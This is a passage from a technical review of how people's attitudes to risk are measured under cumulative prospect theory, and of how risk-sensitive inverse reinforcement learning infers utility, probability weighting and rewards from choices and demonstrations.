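The height of w for gains fell by 18%, but α rose, which partly offset the fall. With these medians, a 50% chance of €100 is worth about €22 in the first session and €21 in the second.

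The evidence for stability is weaker for individuals but still positive. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2013) calls the correlations between the two sessions' parameters moderate. In the later paper, the parameters from the first week predicted the second week's choices better than chance for every participant, so the learned functions contain some lasting information about the person. The parameters are harder to interpret separately, because the group-level estimates of α and θ had a correlation of −0.92. The data could barely distinguish a person who cares more about differences in money from one who chooses more consistently.

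A much larger body of evidence is less encouraging about risk-taking tasks in general. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for questions about people's general willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, which include lottery choices and games such as pumping up a simulated balloon. If the errors were independent, a researcher would need to average about five repetitions of a typical behavioural task to match the reliability of the self-reports. Self-reports can't replace the tasks, though, because an answer such as "I'm fairly willing to take risks" doesn't determine either u or w.

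These averages include many tasks not designed to measure CPT, and better tasks can give more reliable estimates. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and remarkable stability over time for two choice tasks that measured risk aversion and probability weighting, among other things. The estimates correlated well with people's own reports of their financial decisions, but hardly at all with decisions in other important areas. An agent that manages someone's savings could reasonably use functions learned from money gambles, but there is little reason to expect those functions to describe the person's attitude to medical risk.

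Attitudes may also change with events. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people during 2020. Their risk aversion changed from day to day and moved with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospitalisations, although group averages looked stable between survey waves. A researcher who knows the relevant event can include it in the model. Otherwise, the researcher can only treat the changes as noise or question people again periodically.

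### How the question is asked

The estimates in the table are further from the 1992 ones than from each other. A 5% chance of €100 is worth about €1 under the first session's medians and about €10 under the 1992 parameters. This comparison is rough, because the medians of each parameter, taken separately, may not describe any actual person. The tasks also differed. Tversky and Kahneman derived certainty equivalents from lists of sure amounts, while the subjects in the newer experiment chose between pairs of lotteries.

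Shubatt and Yang predict that this difference in method will matter. In their model, people choosing between two options that are hard to compare make noisy but unbiased choices. But when people value a gamble against a list of prices, the same difficulty biases their answers towards the middle of the list. The bias disappears as the probability approaches 0 or 1, because the gamble is then easy to compare with money.

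Suppose someone judges gambles by expected value, but each answer puts 80% weight on that value and 20% on the middle of the list. (In the model, the weights vary with the difficulty of the comparison, but constant weights are enough to show the effect.) On a list from $0 to $100, this person values a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $86. An analyst would infer that the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

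An analyst could instead ask what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $5. The correct answer for this person is 5%, but the pull towards the middle of the probability scale makes it 14%. The analyst would conclude that a 14% chance gets a weight of only 0.05. Similarly, the person says that a sure $95 is as good as an 86% chance of $100, so an 86% chance seems to get a weight of 0.95. The inferred distortion now has the opposite shape, even though the person's underlying preferences have not changed.

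Shubatt and Yang found this reversal in their own experiments. They also studied preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In the aggregate, these reversals disappeared when subjects valued the lotteries in probabilities instead of money.

No single w can fit both sets of answers, so a w measured with certainty equivalents cannot be treated as a fixed trait that applies everywhere. The result is a smaller problem for learning from direct choices, where the model treats errors as noise that depends on how hard the comparison is. A researcher who has to combine formats should give each its own response model and check the fitted w against held-out direct choices.

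### Patterns that appear without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the familiar patterns appear without risk. He described lotteries as sets of boxes containing money. Suppose 5 of 100 boxes contain $100 and the rest are empty. In the lottery, the subject receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, the subject receives the average of all the boxes, which is $5 for certain. The two versions look equally complicated, but the second is only an arithmetic problem. A subject who values the riskless version at $14 has made a mistake that no attitude to risk can explain.

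Oprea found that people's valuations of the riskless versions showed patterns similar to probability weighting and loss aversion, often as strong as in the lotteries. Subjects who showed a pattern more strongly in one version tended to show it more strongly in the other. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in handling complexity, not from preferences about risk.

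In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected that many subjects misunderstood the task. About three quarters made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and someone who confuses the two payment rules will value a riskless set of boxes as if it were a lottery. If the objection is right, the similarity between the versions comes largely from confusion about the instructions and isn't evidence of how people evaluate lotteries they understand. Oprea replied, defending his interpretation.

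Excluding people who made mistakes is not a conclusive test. It removes those who misread the instructions, but it may also remove those who find complicated problems hardest, and Oprea's explanation is about their valuations. A stronger test would make the payment rules impossible to confuse while keeping the calculation equally difficult. If the riskless pattern then vanished, the objection would be right.

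Who is right may not matter much for predicting behaviour. A person who overvalues a 5% chance because averaging is hard will do so again in similar problems, and a fitted w can predict this. The prediction will fail if the problems become easier, for example because a calculator shows the average. Researchers can prepare for this by including some riskless versions of the lotteries in the dataset and fitting the errors people make on them separately. Any distortion that remains in the lottery choices is more likely to reflect an attitude to risk. Researchers need to separate the two before they can decide whether an agent should copy the errors.

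### When nobody shows the whole gamble

In most experiments on CPT, subjects see every outcome and its probability. In real decisions, people often see only the components from which the outcomes and probabilities must be worked out. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) studied how much this matters with 2,640 online participants. They acted as suppliers and chose which of two customers to target with a promotion. Each customer had some probability of buying, the promotion raised it for the chosen customer, and participants earned a fixed amount for each purchase.

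In one problem, a promotion would raise customer A's probability of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Half the participants saw only these numbers. The other half also saw what each decision implied for total purchases. Promoting to B, for example, would result in no purchases with probability 0.81, one with probability 0.18 and two with probability 0.01. The outcomes and their probabilities were the same for both groups, so CPT assigns each option the same value in both.

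The display nonetheless changed people's choices. When the promotion would add equally to either customer's probability, both groups tended to pick the customer who was already more likely to buy. This choice reduces the variance in the number of purchases without changing the expected number. For example, if the customers start at 80% and 10%, raising the first to 90% gives exactly one purchase 82% of the time, while raising the second to 20% does so 68% of the time. The preference for the likelier customer was much weaker among people who saw the full distribution. Its standardised size was 0.77 instead of 1.46 with low payoffs, and 0.73 instead of 1.76 with high ones.

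Hong and colleagues then used a program to search for compact formulas that predicted the choices. For people who saw only the components, the best formulas used the size of the increase and the probability after the promotion, without calculating the expected payoff exactly. For people who saw the distribution, adding a prospect-theoretic evaluation of it to such a formula explained the choices well.

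Prospect-theoretic models also predicted the choices of the first group well, even though these people would have had to work out the distributions themselves. A fitted u and w can therefore predict behaviour that comes from a different process. This is a more serious problem for learning than noise, because a model can fit well and still fail when the display changes. If the display is known, it is enough to fit a separate model for each one. But a researcher can't assume that functions learned from fully described gambles will apply to a task in which people see only the parts.

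### Probabilities that people read and probabilities that they see

People can also learn probabilities by watching outcomes occur. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig compare reading about a medicine's side effects with finding out what a piece of software does by testing it. Research has found systematic differences between the two modes, although in principle both can lead to the same knowledge and decisions. Rare events usually have less influence on choices when people learn about them from experience than from a description.

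Part of the reason may be that people haven't seen the rare event. For example, an agent's policy might gain $4 on 95% of runs and lose $100 on the other 5%, for an average loss of $1.20 per run. Someone who watches ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no loss, and someone who watches twenty has a 36% chance. Most people who watch ten runs would therefore approve of the policy, including people who don't distort probabilities. A researcher who knows that the true probability is 5% and fits w to these approvals will conclude that people ignore rare disasters.

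*Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) separates the way people receive information from the information itself. A stated probability describes the whole population of outcomes, whereas a sample only gives frequencies and leaves the viewer less certain which option is better. Someone told that the chance of a loss is 5% and someone who sees one loss in twenty runs can therefore respond differently even if they have the same distortion function, because the second person has less reason to believe that the chance is 5%.

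When people judge an agent by watching it, the researcher should record which runs each person saw and fit w using those frequencies rather than the true probabilities. This removes the error caused by unseen events, and the model can also allow for uncertainty in small samples. If people's judgments still differ from those they make about described gambles, the model needs a separate distortion function for experience. Showing people more runs helps, but someone would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Describing such events is the only practical way to ask about them, even though people's answers may not predict how they react to what they see.

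### Whether weights depend on ranks

CPT's most distinctive assumption is that the weight on an outcome depends on its rank. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of a smaller prize, Z. A researcher raises Y slightly and asks how much Z must fall to leave the gamble as good as before. The answer depends on the ratio of the weights on Y and Z and on the slopes of u at Y and Z. The researcher then changes X but keeps Y and Z the same, so the slopes don't change.

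If X is the best prize, the 1992 parameters give Y a weight of w⁺(0.7) − w⁺(0.4) = 0.16 and Z a weight of 0.47. With linear utility, an extra dollar on Y offsets a loss of 35 cents on Z. If X falls between Y and Z, Y becomes the best prize and its weight rises to w⁺(0.3) = 0.32, while Z's weight stays the same, so an extra dollar on Y offsets a loss of 68 cents on Z. CPT therefore predicts that the offsetting loss will nearly double when X drops below Y. If weights depend only on each outcome's own probability, it won't change.

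Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) used this approach in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* and found no evidence that the weights changed with rank. Standard parameters implied an effect about ten times as large as any they observed. A separate test ruled out a nearly linear w, which would also have made ranks irrelevant. The violations of dominance implied by the 1979 theory didn't appear either. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people instead dislike complex gambles, a tendency that generalises the familiar attraction to certainty.

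The experiment drew several replies. Wakker objected that it tried to separate two functions that its setting could not identify. Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu argued that it had captured a heuristic and not preferences. This could happen if, in the example, a person ignores X because it is the same before and after the change, and only trades Y against Z. Someone who ignores X can't react to its rank, whatever weights they would use if they considered the whole gamble. But if people often simplify gambles this way outside the laboratory, a descriptive theory should predict the resulting behaviour.

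The dispute affects some methods more than others. The tradeoff method keeps ranks fixed, so the weights cancel under either theory and its measurement of u remains valid. Estimates of w from two-outcome gambles also need little reinterpretation. The dispute matters more when an agent uses w to evaluate a return that can take many values. Distorting each probability separately would give each of a policy's thousand equally likely returns a weight of about 0.014, for a total of 14.5 instead of 1. Agent designers therefore have a good mathematical reason to keep the cumulative rule, but that isn't evidence that people follow the rule. If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, learning u and w more accurately won't fix the agent's predictions for gambles with many outcomes, because the error is in how CPT combines the two functions, and only direct tests on such gambles can guard against it.

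### Finding the reference point

Every fit also needs a reference point. In experiments with money, researchers usually set it to zero, meaning no change from the person's current position. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) compared this rule with others by fitting a model that includes several rules to choices with stakes of up to a week's salary. The most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, the highest amount a person can guarantee by choosing well. The paper found little evidence that people compare outcomes with what they expect to receive.

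Suppose two people with the same u and w choose between an even chance of $100 or $20 and a sure $45. The first person's reference point is the status quo, so all three amounts are gains. With the 1992 parameters, the gamble is worth about $52 to this person, who takes it. The second person's reference point is the security level, $45, so $100 is a gain of $55 and $20 is a loss of $25. The gamble now has a CPT value of −3.1, compared with 0 for the sure amount, so this person takes the $45.

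If the researcher wrongly assumes that the reference point is the status quo, the error will distort one of the fitted functions. The person who uses the security level is indifferent between this gamble and about $41. Fitting that answer with all amounts treated as gains and w unchanged would require lowering α from 0.88 to about 0.16. An agent using this fit would be far too cautious about large gains, and the fit would not capture the loss aversion that caused the answer.

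The researcher can instead include the rule among the things to estimate. Let ρᵣ be the probability that a person uses reference rule r, and let Pᵢ(yᵢ | r) be the probability of the person's answer to question i under that rule. The likelihood of the person's record is then

$$L = \sum_r \rho_r \prod_i P_i(y_i \mid r).$$

The product is inside the sum because each person uses one rule throughout. Questions help identify the rule only if different rules still predict different answers after fitting u, w and λ, so more flexible functions make the rule harder to identify. Varying the sure amount while holding the gamble fixed helps, because this changes the security level but not the status quo.

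A security level also depends on the available options, so a gamble's CPT value can change from one choice to another. This might explain part of the improvement that Peterson and colleagues got by letting utilities depend on both gambles, but their result doesn't identify the cause.

The reference point can also move during a task. Suppose someone has just lost $50 and is offered an even chance to win or lose another $50. If the reference point hasn't moved, the choice is between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, and someone with the 1992 parameters takes the bet. If the person has already accepted the first loss, the same bet offers a gain or a loss of $50, and someone with the same parameters refuses it. A researcher who always measures from zero would see a record containing both answers as inconsistent, and would fit a lower θ, treating a predictable change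 as noise. A researcher who has the history of earlier outcomes can fit a rule for how quickly the reference point adjusts. The person's changing choices alone may not be enough to separate a moving reference point from unstable attitudes to risk.

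## Inferring attitudes to risk from behaviour in sequential tasks

In a sequential task, earlier outcomes affect later choices, as when someone decides whether to bet again after losing $50. Driving across a city or managing savings involves many such choices, and nobody lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities beforehand. A researcher who wants to infer a person's attitudes to risk from these activities may have only a record of what the person did.

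Inverse reinforcement learning methods interpret such records by searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour of a person, the "expert", rather than for a good policy. The earliest methods assume that the expert acts optimally. Maximum-entropy methods allow for noise by assuming that the expert chooses each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. With only two courses of action, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

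Most of these methods also assume that the expert cares only about the average return. Suppose a commuter chooses a route that always takes 30 minutes over one that takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth because of a traffic jam. The second route is faster on average, at 24 minutes. A researcher who assumes risk neutrality has to conclude that the commuter likes something else about the first route, perhaps the scenery. The researcher will wrongly predict that the commuter takes the first route even on days when a jam is impossible.

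*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) credits Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) with introducing risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning. They modelled the expert's attitude to risk with a coherent risk metric, a rule for scoring uncertain costs that satisfies certain axioms. They inferred only the metric when the reward was known, and both when it wasn't. However, they assumed that chance events don't depend on what the expert does, as with the weather on a journey. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) dropped this assumption and used a model based on prospect theory, in which the expert chooses actions noisily. Their algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step to fit the observed behaviour.

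### Drivers merging into a roundabout

In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) fitted CPT to real traffic data. A driver about to enter a roundabout can pass in front of an approaching car or yield to it. The outcome of yielding is certain, but passing is a gamble because the other car may not give way, forcing the driver to brake.

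They fitted the model in stages. First, they used stretches of driving without such a decision to infer a reward function, a weighted sum of four features: speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and distance from the other car. Next, they calculated the best reward the driver could get by yielding, by passing if the other car gave way, and by passing if it didn't. They took the probability that the other car gives way from a formula:

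$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,T_{\text{driver}} - T_{\text{other}}}},$$

where each T is the number of seconds the car needs to reach the point where their paths cross. Finally, they fitted α and γ to the drivers' decisions with the logistic choice rule.

The data were 67 pairs of trajectories. The estimates were α = 0.98, which makes utility almost linear, and γ = 0.67, not far from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 0.61. All outcomes counted as gains from a reference point of zero, so the model has no loss aversion. It used the same α and γ for all the drivers.

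The estimate of γ depends heavily on the formula for p. In a lottery experiment, the researcher sets the probabilities and tells people what they are. Nobody told these drivers the probabilities, and their beliefs may differ from the formula. Suppose drivers think a head start matters half as much as the formula implies. With a three-second head start, the formula gives a 95% chance that the other car yields, but the drivers believe it is 82%. When they are three seconds behind, the formula gives 5% and they believe 18%. Even if these drivers don't distort the probabilities they believe, they will seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

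The published equation for the value of passing also appears to have its two weights swapped. With γ = 0.67, a 90% chance that the other car yields should get a weight of 0.76, but the printed equation gives it 0.24. A misprint alone would not affect the estimate of γ, but the estimate would be meaningless if the fitting program contained the same mistake.

The CPT model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based only on arrival times. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct answers out of 22, so the difference may come from three merges. A neural network scored 97% when the test included moments from the same encounters it had trained on, but 65% on new encounters. Sun and colleagues report no test of their model without the distortion, so its accuracy may come more from the inferred reward function than from CPT.

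### Two players who reason about each other

In driving, the main source of uncertainty is another person, who is also making predictions. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, modelled this kind of interaction with two simulated people who must leave a room by different doors without colliding. Each person has a level of reasoning. A level-1 person expects the other to accommodate their moves, while a level-2 person expects the other to be level-1 and therefore pushy. The model uses CPT to describe how each person weighs the other's possible next moves.

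The same distortion function makes level-1 players more careful and level-2 players less careful. Level-1 players think the other player will probably give way. They underweight this high probability, so they act more cautiously, and two of them reach the doors safely more often than two risk-neutral level-1 players do. Level-2 players think the other player is unlikely to give way. They overweight that small chance and fail more often than their risk-neutral counterparts. A researcher who doesn't know the players' levels could easily mistake a difference in reasoning for a difference in attitude to risk.

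Tian and colleagues' algorithm estimated γ and 25 reward weights for each player, but not α, and updated the probability of each level of reasoning after every move. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it identified the two players' levels correctly 86% and 92% of the time. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral method. That method also ignored levels of reasoning and treated each player separately, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of CPT alone.

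| | Roundabout merging | Two-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Utility exponent α | Fitted: 0.98 | Fixed: 0.7 |
| Distortion parameter γ | Fitted: 0.67 | Fitted; true value 0.5 |
| Reward weights | Fitted beforehand, from other driving | Fitted together with γ |
| Losses and λ | None | None |
| Beliefs about the other party | Formula based on arrival times | Inferred level of reasoning |
| Data | 67 pairs of real trajectories | 100 simulated demonstrations |

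The simulated players followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumed, so the result is a successful recovery test. It does not show whether the model fits people.

### Utility of the whole return

Lazzati and Metelli study a simpler model and establish more precisely what behaviour can reveal about it. Their expert chooses the policy π that maximises the expected utility of the return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big)\Big].$$

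Here H is the number of steps and r_h, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reward at step h. The utility function u is continuous and strictly increasing, with u(0) = 0 and u(H) = H to fix its unit. The model has no distortion function, so it is an expected-utility model and not CPT. It also has no losses, and it takes the reward function as given.

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the expert's action depends only on the present situation. This fails here because money already earned changes how a person values the next gamble. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person chooses between a sure €50 and a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to take the risk if they already have €1,000.

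Suppose the risky action pays off half the time and utility is the square root of the return. A person who has earned nothing so far takes the safe €50, because its utility is 7.07 and the gamble's expected utility is 6.12. If the same person has already earned €1,000, the safe action has a utility of 32.40 and the gamble 32.77, so the person gambles. These choices are consistent, but they would look random under a method that ignores past earnings.

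The remedy for planning is to add the reward collected so far to the description of the situation. The agent then gets nothing until the last step, when it receives the utility of the total. With this change, ordinary dynamic programming works: it finds the best action at the last step for every situation and total, then at the step before, and so on. Ignoring the past can be costly. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's constructions, the best policy that does so falls short by about 0.4 on a utility scale from 0 to 4. (They report a gap of 0.5, but the equation behind that figure has no real solution.)

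If the environment involves no chance, an agent maximises any increasing u by collecting as much reward as possible. We therefore can't learn anything about u from behaviour in such an environment, however much of it we observe.

### What one environment leaves open

Even with chance, one environment usually leaves many possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli call a utility function compatible with an expert's policy if no other policy has a higher expected utility under it. In a two-step example, the expert picks the first of these options:

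- a return of 1 with probability 0.4, 1.5 with probability 0.5, or 2 with probability 0.1
- a return of 1 with probability 0.2, or 1.5 with probability 0.8

Since u(2) = 2, the choice implies that

$$u(1.5) - u(1) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big[u(2) - u(1)\big].$$

The expert chose the first option even though the second has the higher average (1.4 against 1.35), so the expert isn't risk-neutral. Beyond this inequality, we can infer nothing else from the choice. For example, u(1) could be 0.2 or 1.7. Watching the expert repeat the choice would not narrow the set of possible utility functions.

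This ambiguity matters for **prediction**. In another example, the expert prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. Two compatible functions assign these utilities:

| Return | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Now the second option changes to a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.60 under both functions. The expert's original choice is worth 0.51 under the first function and 0.75 under the second, so the expert would switch under the first but not under the second. Lazzati and Metelli construct a similar reversal by changing the rewards instead of the probabilities.

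For imitation, they consider an expert who takes a sure return of 0.5 when the alternatives are a 9% chance of 1 and nothing. One utility function compatible with this choice assigns 0.1 to both the sure return and the gamble. Another assigns them 1.099 and 0.099. An agent trained on the first function might take the gamble, which would lose 91% of the attainable utility for an expert who has the second. A researcher who only needs to reproduce behaviour in the same environment can avoid this loss by copying the expert's actions directly.

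The assessment of other policies can also fail. If an expert picks a sure return of 2 over a sure return of 1, every increasing utility function is compatible with the choice, so a policy that returns 1 could have a utility of 0.1 or 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

These are worst cases, and some of them involve strange-looking functions. Few people would value 0.75 only slightly more than 0.25 but value 1 a hundred times as much as 0.75. If the researcher assumes a power function in the prediction example, the expert's first choice implies an exponent of at least 1, and the forecast changes only if the exponent is above about 5.6. Assuming a formula can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity, but part of the answer then comes from the formula, as with single-prize gambles.

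### Watching the expert in many environments

Demonstrations from several environments shrink the set of possible utility functions, because the agent's utility function u must be compatible with every demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli prove that u becomes identifiable if the researcher knows every optimal deterministic policy for every possible set of rewards and probabilities. The result requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

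The proof builds a series of gambles. One action leads to a return G for sure, and the other leads to a return of H with probability q and a return of 1 otherwise. The researcher varies q until both actions are optimal, at which point

$$u(G) = q\,H + (1-q)\,u(1).$$

This gives u(G) for any G between 1 and H once u(1) is known. Three gambles of the same kind, with returns of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and H, provide enough equations to find u(1). Suppose H = 2 and the expert is indifferent at probabilities of 0.543, 0.566 and 0.707. The equations give u(1) = 1.41, which is the value for a square-root function on this scale.

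This is a form of the probability-equivalent method, so it also gives the wrong u if the expert distorts probabilities. With enough environments, however, no u would fit all the distorted answers, which would at least alert the researcher to the problem.

The theorem also requires more than real observation can provide. The researcher must see the expert act in infinitely many environments and learn of every tie between actions, but an indifferent person just picks one action, which does not reveal the tie. Choosing a few informative environments is more realistic. Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to choose them, using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, instead of a utility function.

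### Two algorithms for finite data

For ordinary datasets, Lazzati and Metelli measure how far a utility function is from being compatible. They add up the gaps between the best attainable expected utility in each environment and what the expert achieved there. Both of their algorithms use this total, and both need recordings of the expert, the reward functions, and a simulator to estimate how each environment responds to actions.

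The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a candidate utility function. It estimates the expert's average utility from the recordings, calculates the best possible average by dynamic programming, and accepts the candidate if the total shortfall is below a chosen threshold.

TRACTOR-UL searches for a compatible utility function. In each round, it finds the best policy for its current guess and compares the returns from that policy with the expert's. It raises the utility of returns the expert gets more often and lowers the utility of those the expert gets less often. Suppose the expert takes a sure return of 0.5, while the best policy for the current guess takes a 60% chance of 1. The update raises u(0.5) and lowers u(1) by 60% of that amount. The algorithm then makes the smallest correction that keeps the function increasing and no steeper than a set limit. It outputs the average of the functions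 from all rounds.

Both algorithms round rewards to a grid, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and tracking them all would be impractical. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, TRACTOR-UL is very likely to find a function whose total shortfall is below any chosen error. Halving the error requires about sixteen times as many recordings. The guarantee doesn't mean that the function is close to the expert's own, since both functions in the imitation example have a shortfall of zero.

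### Fifteen people in a five-step task

Lazzati and Metelli then gave 15 members of their laboratory complete information about a five-step task with monetary rewards, and asked which action they would take for each combination of situation, step and amount already collected. Ten of the 15 chose actions that depended on the amount.

This is direct evidence against methods that ignore past reward, although the sample is small and the choices were hypothetical. Asking separately about each amount may also have suggested to participants that the amount should matter.

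The result is weaker evidence for this particular model. A person with CPT preferences would also respond to past reward if the reference point stayed at the starting level or only partly adjusted after each gain. The other five participants don't refute the model, because someone with linear or exponential utility never needs to consider past reward. With exponential utility, past earnings multiply the utilities of all options by the same factor.

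When TRACTOR-UL ran on the participants' answers, it converged much faster with very large steps. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this partly to the number of compatible utility functions, since having many makes it easier to find one. In simulations with several environments, the best step size could be much smaller. Fast convergence in a single environment can therefore be a sign that the data do little to constrain u.

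### What a distortion function would change

Adding w to this model would remove two properties that make it tractable. The first is that under expected utility, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas under CPT randomising can be strictly better. Suppose someone with the 1992 functions can choose between a 20% chance of $50 and a 5% chance of $110. The certainty equivalents are about $10.90 and $11.00. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 10% chance of $50 and a 2.5% chance of $110, which has a certainty equivalent of about $12.70. Each prize is half as likely as before, but halving a small probability p reduces w(p) by less than half.

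This person strictly prefers the mixture, but an observer who sees them alternate between the options might mistake the alternation for noise or indifference. The researcher has to estimate how often the person chooses each option, which requires many observations of the same situation. Even then, the logistic choice rule could account for the variation with a low θ.

Dynamic programming also fails. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of reaching a second stage and otherwise gets nothing. At the second stage, they choose between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. With the 1992 functions, the sure $40 is better at that stage, with a value of 25.7 against 24.2. At the start, though, the choice is between a 10% chance of $40, with a value of 4.8, and a 5% chance of $100, with a value of 7.6. The person should plan to gamble, but will want to take the $40 if they reach the second stage.

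Because dynamic programming solves the second stage first, it selects the $40 and misses the better plan. Keeping track of past reward doesn't help, because the person has collected nothing in either case. The conflict can't arise under expected utility, since the 10% chance multiplies the value of both options equally.

This also makes a single observed action harder to interpret. If a person takes the $40, the researcher can't tell whether that person has the 1992 functions and reconsidered on arrival, or has different functions and kept to a plan. Asking the person for a plan in advance and then watching what they do would help separate the two explanations.

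TRACTOR-UL could still adjust u for a fixed w, since the CPT value of a set of gains is a weighted sum of their utilities. The difficulty is that dynamic programming no longer finds the best policy in each round.

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by applying CPT at each step instead of once to the whole return. Dynamic programming then works, provided that all rewards are at least 1, but this is a different theory of behaviour. Suppose someone with linear utility has to win two even-chance draws to get $100. The 1992 distortion function gives a value of $29 if it is applied once to the overall 25% chance, but about $18 if it is applied to the 50% chance at each step. A γ fitted to one version therefore shouldn't be used in an agent that follows the other.

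### Inferring uncertain rewards with a fixed distortion

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include a distortion function but choose it in advance. They infer a probability distribution for the reward of each action instead of a single number. Matching the expert's average return isn't enough to infer this distribution, because rewards with the same average can differ greatly in their spread.

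Their method looks for rewards under which the expert's return is at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given threshold. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward distributions to reduce violations of this condition and improving the learner's policy. It normally evaluates policies by their CVaR at the 5% level, which is the average of the worst 5% of returns. This is equivalent to distorting the probabilities of returns with a w that gives weight only to the worst 5%.

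In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and detected that the second goal's reward varied, which a method that matched only averages missed.

The variability the method infers must depend on the distortion it assumes. Suppose an agent finds a normally distributed reward with a mean of 1 exactly as good as a sure reward of 0. If the agent judges a reward by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, the standard deviation must be 0.48. If it uses the worst 20%, the standard deviation must be 0.71. Someone who sees only the agent's choice can't tell whether the reward is riskier or the agent is more cautious.

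Wu and colleagues found that the exact risk measure made little difference as long as it was fairly close to the expert's own preference. In their simulated robot tasks with random penalties, they trained the experts with CVaR, the same kind of risk measure that the method assumed. They also applied the method to mice exploring an arena, and the inferred average rewards correlated with recorded dopamine levels at about 0.3. Nobody had measured the mice's attitude to risk, so the researchers had to assume one. They list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work.

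## Learning the reward and the attitude to risk together

Lazzati and Metelli needed to know the reward to learn the utility, and Wu and colleagues had to assume an attitude to risk to learn the reward. Often a researcher knows neither. The owner of a delivery robot can't say in advance how many seconds of delay they would accept to keep the robot another 10 centimetres away from pedestrians, and has probably never measured their own u and w. The researcher then has to learn both the reward and the attitude to risk from the same choices.

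### How the reward absorbs utility

Suppose a person chooses between prospects whose outcomes are not amounts of money. If r(o) is the reward of outcome o, the CPT value depends on the outcome only through u(r(o)). Take any continuous, increasing function g with g(0) = 0. Replace the reward r(o) with g(r(o)), and replace u(x) with u(g⁻¹(x)). Then

$$u\big(g^{-1}(g(r(o)))\big) = u(r(o)).$$

Every outcome keeps its subjective value, its rank and its side of the reference point, so every prospect keeps its CPT value, whatever w is. We therefore can't tell the two descriptions apart by observing choices between prospects. In particular, all the curvature could be in the reward, with u a straight line. Loss aversion can also be absorbed into the reward. Someone with λ = 2.25 makes the same choices as someone with λ = 1 who considers every bad outcome 2.25 times as bad.

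The distortion function survives, because it acts on probabilities, which the reward can't change. Take three outcomes: dinner, a cup of coffee, and nothing, which is the reference point. A person who distorts probabilities according to the 1992 formula might give these answers:

- A sure coffee is as good as a 50% chance of dinner.
- A 50% chance of coffee is as good as a 9% chance of dinner.
- An even chance of dinner or coffee is as good as an 86% chance of dinner.

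Let dinner have a subjective value of 1. The first answer makes coffee worth w(0.5). The second then implies that w(0.09) = w(0.5)², and the third that w(0.86) = w(0.5) + [1 − w(0.5)]w(0.5). Someone who gave the same first answer without distorting probabilities would say 25% and 75% instead of 9% and 86%. Someone who squares probabilities would also answer 25% to the second question but 66% to the third, so the third question resolves the power confound of single-prize gambles. With enough combinations of probabilities, answers about three outcomes can in principle determine all of w for gains without the researcher having to know what a coffee is worth.

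These answers also show that coffee has 0.42 times the subjective value of dinner. As in the earlier coffee example, the ratio of their rewards depends on u, and is 0.42 if u is linear but 0.18 if u is a square root. An agent that only chooses between lotteries over dinner, coffee and nothing doesn't need to know which u is right, since it can use u(r(o)) directly. Separating u from r matters when rewards accumulate over several steps, when the agent has to apply the person's attitude to risk to new outcomes, or when its designer wants it to pursue what the person values without copying that attitude.

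### Assumptions that restore the separation

The argument works because r can be any function of the outcome. One way to block it is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$r(o) = k_1 f_1(o) + \dots + k_n f_n(o),$$

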